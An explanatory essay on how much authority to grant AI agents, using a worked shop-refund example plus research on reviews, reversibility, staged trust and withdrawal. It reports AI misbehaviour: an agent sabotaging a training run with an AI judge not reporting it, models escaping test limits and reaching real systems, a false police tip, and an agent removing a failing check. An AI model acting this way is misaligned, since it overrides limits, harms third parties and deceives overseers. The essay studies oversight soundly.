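If a review costs $1 and catches 80% of mistakes, and each caught mistake saves $36, reviews break even at a mistake rate of 1/(0.8 × 36), or about 3.5%. Below that rate, the shop would spend more on reviews than it saved.

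Above an error rate of about 27%, even a reviewed agent costs the shop more than having clerks do the work. Each review costs $1, some mistakes still get through, and the shop saves nothing on the ones a clerk catches because she has to handle those refunds herself. The shop should therefore let the agent act alone below 3.5%, review its work between 3.5% and 27%, and leave the work to clerks above that.

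Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose a similar three-way rule. They divide the trust that an agent's current information and plan deserve by the destructive potential of the action. The agent acts alone if the ratio is high, a person decides if it is middling, and the software refuses if it is low. They stress that an agent's trustworthiness changes while it works but its permissions usually don't. For example, a refund agent that has just read a message containing hidden instructions can still send the same payments as before. Calculating the ratio requires numbers for trust and risk, and a shop that has measured its error rates and losses for each kind of request already has reasonable ones.

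The value of a review depends heavily on the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, testers caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and 5% after many approvals. Suppose the agent gets 15% of refunds wrong and the manager assumes that clerks catch 80% of the mistakes. She expects to gain $1.32 per refund, or about $7,900 a month on 6,000 refunds. If the clerks actually catch 5%, the shop loses $1.73 per refund, or about $10,400 a month, even if reviewing costs nothing.

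A clerk who catches fewer than 28% of the agent's mistakes isn't worth $1 a review, whatever the agent's error rate. Without the clerk, the shop does better to let the agent act alone if it is right more than 90% of the time, and to take the work away from it otherwise.

One way to keep *d* high is to give reviewers less to review. Management researchers use *span of control* for the number of people one manager can supervise properly. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need to establish the span of control for AI agents, or how many an expert can oversee without getting too tired or missing too much. They expect it to be lower for critical work, which makes that work more expensive to supervise.

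A second AI model would be a cheaper reviewer, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first. DeBardeleben describes a simulated case from Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to. An AI judge that read the record did not report the sabotage, because it shared the objection. DeBardeleben proposes giving the reviewer different information, a different job or a separately developed model, and preferably a combination of these.

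### Changing the stakes

The shop can also reduce the evidence it needs by making mistakes less expensive. If it keeps backups, and restoring a deleted record costs $200 in staff time, the break-even rate for deletions falls from 99.996% to 98%.

| Action | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Success rate needed | Faultless trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $40 | $4 | $36 | 90% | About 30 |
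| Deletion, with a backup that always works | $4 | $200 | 98% | About 150 |
| Deletion, with a backup that fails one time in 100 | $4 | $1,200 on average | 99.7% | About 900 |
| Deletion, with no backup | $4 | $100,000 | 99.996% | About 75,000 |

A reversible action needs far less evidence than an irreversible one, provided that someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Tomašev and colleagues say that reversibility should help decide how a task is delegated, along with other features such as criticality (how bad a failure would be) and verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to check the result).

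Verifiability affects both the cost of a check, *c*, and the share of errors it catches, *d*. A program can compare a lost-parcel claim with the courier's records for perhaps a cent and catch nine mistakes in ten, so the check is worth keeping unless the agent's error rate is below 0.03%. A clerk takes much longer to judge whether a jacket is badly made, and may well be wrong. Even a perfect review isn't worthwhile if it costs more than $3.60, since the clerk could do the whole job for $4.

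Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting up work that is hard to check until each part has a result that someone can verify. A jacket claim could be split into whether the customer bought the jacket from the shop, whether the claim is in time, and whether the wear is a defect. A program can check the first two, leaving only the third for a clerk to judge. Splitting takes extra work, and they accept that some tasks are so short and safe that formal arrangements for delegating them are not worthwhile. For high-stakes work, monitoring an agent may be so expensive that it is cheaper to employ a person.

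Spending limits reduce *L* directly, because with a $50 limit a misread decimal point can't turn a $40 refund into a $4,000 one. A daily limit has to be high enough for an ordinary busy day, so it still allows large losses on a bad day. Limits also send some genuine large claims to the clerks' queue, so those customers wait longer.

### Evidence for the limits

A limit reduces the stakes only if it works. In the table, a backup that fails one time in 100 raises the number of trials needed from 150 to 900, because the rare failure accounts for $1,000 of the $1,200 average loss. A shop that has never tried to restore a record doesn't know which of these numbers applies to it.

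Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Any assessment of what the models would do in a sealed environment, however careful, therefore didn't apply.

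The company then looked for similar faults elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors reviewed records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running programs. They did find several sandboxes that engineers had set up incorrectly. Models had made use of these mistakes but had not compromised any outside system. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks an action if a model seems to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet.

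The shop can test the limits it sets on the agent in a similar way. Every morning, an engineer could send the payment software a request for $51 from the agent's account and confirm that it refuses. DeBardeleben recommends running a risky change through the whole arrangement to see whether the monitor catches it, and checking that staff can still undo a wrong action under pressure. These tests are usually much easier than testing the agent, because a payment limit does one simple thing and a wrong result is obvious.

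### Granting authority in stages

Almost no organisation will collect 75,000 faultless deletions before letting an agent delete anything. Organisations usually give the agent a little authority, watch what happens and then give it more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this *confidence bootstrapping* and calculate how fast an organisation can safely extend that authority.

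One method estimates how likely a system is to get through a certain amount of further work without a mishap, rather than trying to show that it will be safe for its whole life. Before the system starts work, the assessor states how confident she is that it has no fault that could cause a mishap. The method then assumes the worst about the remaining possibilities.

Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the system has no fault, and the system has had no mishap so far. The worst case is a fault that had about a 70% chance of staying hidden until now. If the system goes on to do five times as much work as it has already done, such a fault will probably cause a mishap. But because the assessor thinks a fault is unlikely, the overall chance of finishing that work without a mishap is still about 94%.

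| Further work, compared with the record so far | Starting confidence needed to be 95% sure of no mishap |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| Half as much | 72% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | Almost 95% |

Littlewood and Strigini showed that an assessor who knew nothing beforehand could be 95% sure only for a period one nineteenth as long as the record, so even modest prior confidence helps a great deal. But as the last row shows, someone who wants to be sure about 100 times as much work as the record covers has to be almost that sure already, and the record adds practically nothing.

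Bishop and colleagues illustrate the stages with a self-driving car. An assessor who is 80% confident at the start, and wants to be 90% sure of no mishap at each stage, can allow three times as much driving as the cars have already done. One car drives for a month. If there are no mishaps, three cars can drive for the next month and nine for the month after that. The fleet has then completed 13 months of driving, which supports another 39 months, or a little over four months for each of the nine cars.

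The shop still has to decide whether a stage is worth the risk. Suppose a simple program lets the agent delete only accounts that customers closed more than seven years ago, and the manager is 92% confident that this program will never let through a record the shop needs. After 200 correct deletions, she can be 95% sure that the next 1,000 will also be correct. Those deletions would save $4,000 of clerks' time, but a 5% chance of losing $100,000 costs $5,000 on average, so she should refuse. If she had been 98% confident at the start, she would now be 99% sure, the average loss would fall to $1,000, and the stage would be worth allowing.

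This depends on the program being simple enough to be free of dangerous faults. For a complex system, such as the agent itself, an assessor can only start from the belief that the failure rate is below some tiny figure. The method then works only while failures at that rate would add little to the risk. If she believes that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, a million kilometres of test driving adds about 1%. If she believes that an agent makes at most one error in 10,000 deletions, 100 deletions add the same 1%. To go much further, she needs other evidence, such as more tests or a better understanding of how the system works.

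A fast rollout also uses up a safe period quickly. If a fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time. Five times as much further driving would bring the total to six times the present one, which the fleet reaches in √6, or about 2.45, times the period so far. A year without a mishap therefore supports about another year and a half, rather than the five years a fleet of constant size would take to drive that distance. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, doubling production after five years cuts the safe period ahead from 7.2 years to 5.8. A supplier can copy a refund agent to a thousand more shops in an afternoon, so permission based on a number of refunds could run out within days.

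Some safety engineers reject the approach for anything that puts the public at risk. Safe Autonomy's *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk abstract, argues that a clean record in early testing is not enough to justify more testing on public roads, and that starting from a belief that the system is "probably perfect" doesn't solve the problem. It makes the same objection to phased software updates, and suggests that each stage should depend on a safety case instead.

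Much of this objection is right. Engineers have been confident in systems with surprisingly frequent faults. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. A fault like that would have about a 74% chance of not appearing in 20 flights. The people near the first vehicles also bear the risk whether or not the later stages go ahead. But the two positions are close, because the starting confidence needs a source, and a safety case is a good one.

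Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough and will need no changes. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that this may be impossible to show for systems based on machine learning. They would accept a system whose expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, if feedback after deployment can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty quickly. For the shop, that would mean checking a random sample of unreviewed refunds every week from the first day, because complaints alone would miss most overpayments.

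### When authority should lapse

Confidence bootstrapping assumes that neither the system nor its work changes, so a new version of the model can't automatically move on to the next stage. A sensible grant of authority names the version it applies to and expires when that version changes, and the agent goes back a stage. An expiry date helps with slower changes, such as new kinds of fraud, because someone has to review the evidence again before renewing the permission.

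The agent should also lose its authority if its record gets worse, and the shop should decide beforehand what counts as worse. Suppose clerks check 100 of the agent's unreviewed refunds each week, and the shop stops the agent if they find six or more mistakes. An agent with a 2% error rate would trigger the rule in fewer than two weeks out of 100, while one whose error rate had risen to 10% would trigger it in about 94. A manager who relied on impressions would probably act later, because people's confidence in a system is slow to follow its accuracy.

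Disasters need a stricter rule, at least at first. In Bishop and colleagues' method, a single mishap removes all confidence in further operation, and they consider this right for a new system. But even an acceptable system will eventually have a mishap. If the acceptable rate is one in ten million journeys, an acceptable system has about a 10% chance of a mishap in its first million journeys and 50% in its first seven million. Permanently withdrawing permission after one mishap would therefore eventually ban every acceptable system. Bishop and colleagues admit that their method can't yet distinguish an acceptable system that was unlucky from a bad one.

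### Taking authority back

Anthropic withdrew authority from its own models twice in 2026. In July, it began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests, found that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic went further in October, cutting off live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It had found Claude models using a flaw in a university's server to run commands, submitting real forms against instructions, and getting around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

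Withdrawing access from every evaluation can be justified even when the incidents had little effect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it can't finish the task as given. Several models did this in quite different tasks. For example, some used link-shortening services to get past a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had set to block unwanted actions. If a model tends to work around limits, evidence of this in one task reduces confidence in all the tasks that depend on limits. Stopping internal tests is also much less disruptive than stopping a service that customers depend on.

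The hard part of withdrawing authority is knowing when to do it. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police department found the delay unacceptable. Over the same 72 days, a refund agent that handles 200 requests a day would process about 14,400.

Anthropic's condition for restoring access is clear in principle, but it is unclear what would meet it. The Tribune reports that the company tested its new blocking tools on the cases it had found, and that they blocked all of them. That test is necessary but weak, because the engineers presumably knew those cases when they built the tools, and a model that looks for ways around restrictions may find one that isn't on the list. Better evidence would come from new attempts to get around the restrictions by people or other models that hadn't seen how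 the tools work.

### Does it matter that an AI system has nothing to lose?

The formulas treat a clerk and an agent alike if they have the same success rate. DeBardeleben thinks this leaves out *accountability asymmetry*, meaning that the clerk has a career to lose and the agent doesn't.

DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening the error tolerance or removing the check that detects the problem. A scientist could do the same, but would know that they might face consequences later. The agent might correctly predict that the change would hide a fault and still make it, if its developers had rewarded it for finishing. Better prediction would help it do the job, but could also help it find more effective shortcuts.

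Suppose a clerk and the agent have each been right on 490 of 500 audited refunds. For next month's ordinary refunds, these records support giving both the same authority. The clerk's wish to keep her job is not an additional reason to trust her with those refunds, because it already helped produce her 98% accuracy.

The difference matters for cases that the audit didn't include. If a misplaced decimal point produces a $40,000 refund, the clerk has a strong personal reason to stop and ask, even if nobody has tested her on such a case. The agent may also stop, but the shop has to test for that or set a limit. This is a reason to rely on a person's record somewhat further beyond the tested conditions than an agent's, but not a very strong one, since employees also hide mistakes to protect their jobs. DeBardeleben warns against giving AI systems a similar interest in their own future, because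 a system that wanted to keep its authority might conceal its defects or resist being shut down.

The usual reply, which DeBardeleben partly accepts, is that the organisation bears the consequences instead, but this works only for losses that reach the organisation. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund, and one in four such customers complains and gets the money. On average, the shop keeps $30 from each wrong refusal. If the shop counts only its own money, *L* is negative, so no success rate is too low.

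The customer's loss has to enter the calculation through the law, a regulator or the shop's own decision to count it. The Post Office case shows how slowly this can happen, since the prosecutions began about twenty years before the High Court found against Horizon. An organisation is accountable for its AI only as far as the people it harms can find out what happened and prove it.

### Whose decision is it?

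A shop may risk its own money on an agent, but some delegations can be wrong even when the system works well. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that the legitimacy of a delegation is a separate matter from the reliability of the system, and sets five conditions for it:

- **Authorisation.** The user has chosen what to delegate and can take it back. Accepting general terms or leaving a default setting alone isn't enough.
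- **Bounded scope.** The authority has clear limits, such as a spending limit or a list of tasks.
- **Intelligible oversight.** The user can find out what the system did, under what authority and for what purpose, without having to understand how the model works.
- **Contestability.** The user can interrupt, change or refuse what the system does.
- **Preservation of practical capacities.** The user keeps the skills needed to supervise the work and judge it.

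The Australian had authorised his agent to get him into a gym class, but not to remove someone else from the waiting list to do it, so the agent exceeded the scope of its authority. Its success rate would not have revealed this, because it did get him into the class.

The last condition is the most demanding, and it goes beyond safety. Mateescu is concerned about what people lose when systems run parts of their lives in the background, even if nothing goes wrong. Many people wouldn't mind forgetting how to process refunds, and it's not clear that they would be worse off. But the condition also matters in practice, because clerks who haven't decided a claim for two years will probably catch fewer of the agent's mistakes. The shop could have clerks settle a random 5% of requests from scratch. At 6,000 requests a month, this would cost about $1,200 of their time, and comparing their decisions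 with the agent's would also show how often they disagree.

Mateescu's five conditions protect the person who delegates. The customer whose claim was refused delegated nothing and may not know that an agent made the decision. The shop could meet all five conditions and still leave her with no way to appeal, so it owes her a separate right to contest the result.

### Rare disasters

Average gains and losses are a good guide when the shop will make the same decision thousands of times and can absorb the losses from its mistakes, but they can be very misleading when one mistake could end the business.

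Suppose an authority would earn the shop $24,000 a year but carry a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The average loss is $10,000 a year, so by the formula it is worth granting. But if the shop is worth $200,000, it has an 18% chance of going bankrupt within 20 years. The shop may also underestimate the risk, because it can't lose more than it has. Its own average loss is only $2,000 a year, and customers and creditors bear the rest, so it would gain on average even if the authority earned only $3,000 a year.

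A chain of 1,000 such shops could pay for about ten losses a year out of its gains, as long as the failures were independent. But if every shop uses the same model, one bad update could make them all fail in the same week. The average loss is the same, but the chain would then have a 1% chance of losing $1 billion at once. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few kinds of agent makes failures more likely to happen together and spread. An insurer that covered the shops would have the same problem.

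The probabilities are also least reliable when the potential loss is largest. If a correct action gains $4 and a mistake loses $10 million, the break-even failure rate is one in 2.5 million. Showing that a system fails less often than that would take about 7.5 million trials without a failure, or more than a century at 6,000 a month. One assessor might estimate the rate at one in a million and another at one in ten million, which would lead them to opposite conclusions, and the shop could not collect a long enough record to show who was right.

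Bishop and colleagues point out that people can reasonably care about different measures of risk. A firm that pays compensation for each accident wants to know how many accidents there will be. A public authority may want to know the chance of any accident at all, and it can refuse permission when that chance is above a fixed level, however large the gains are. A fixed limit avoids weighing a disaster against many small savings, but the authority still needs an estimate of the chance.

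Making a disaster impossible, or at least much smaller, is often easier than estimating how likely it is. The shop could keep a copy of its records in an account that the agent has no password for, and test the copy by restoring a few records every month. If the restores work, the two assessors don't need to agree about the agent, because any records it damages would cost at most $200 each to fix.
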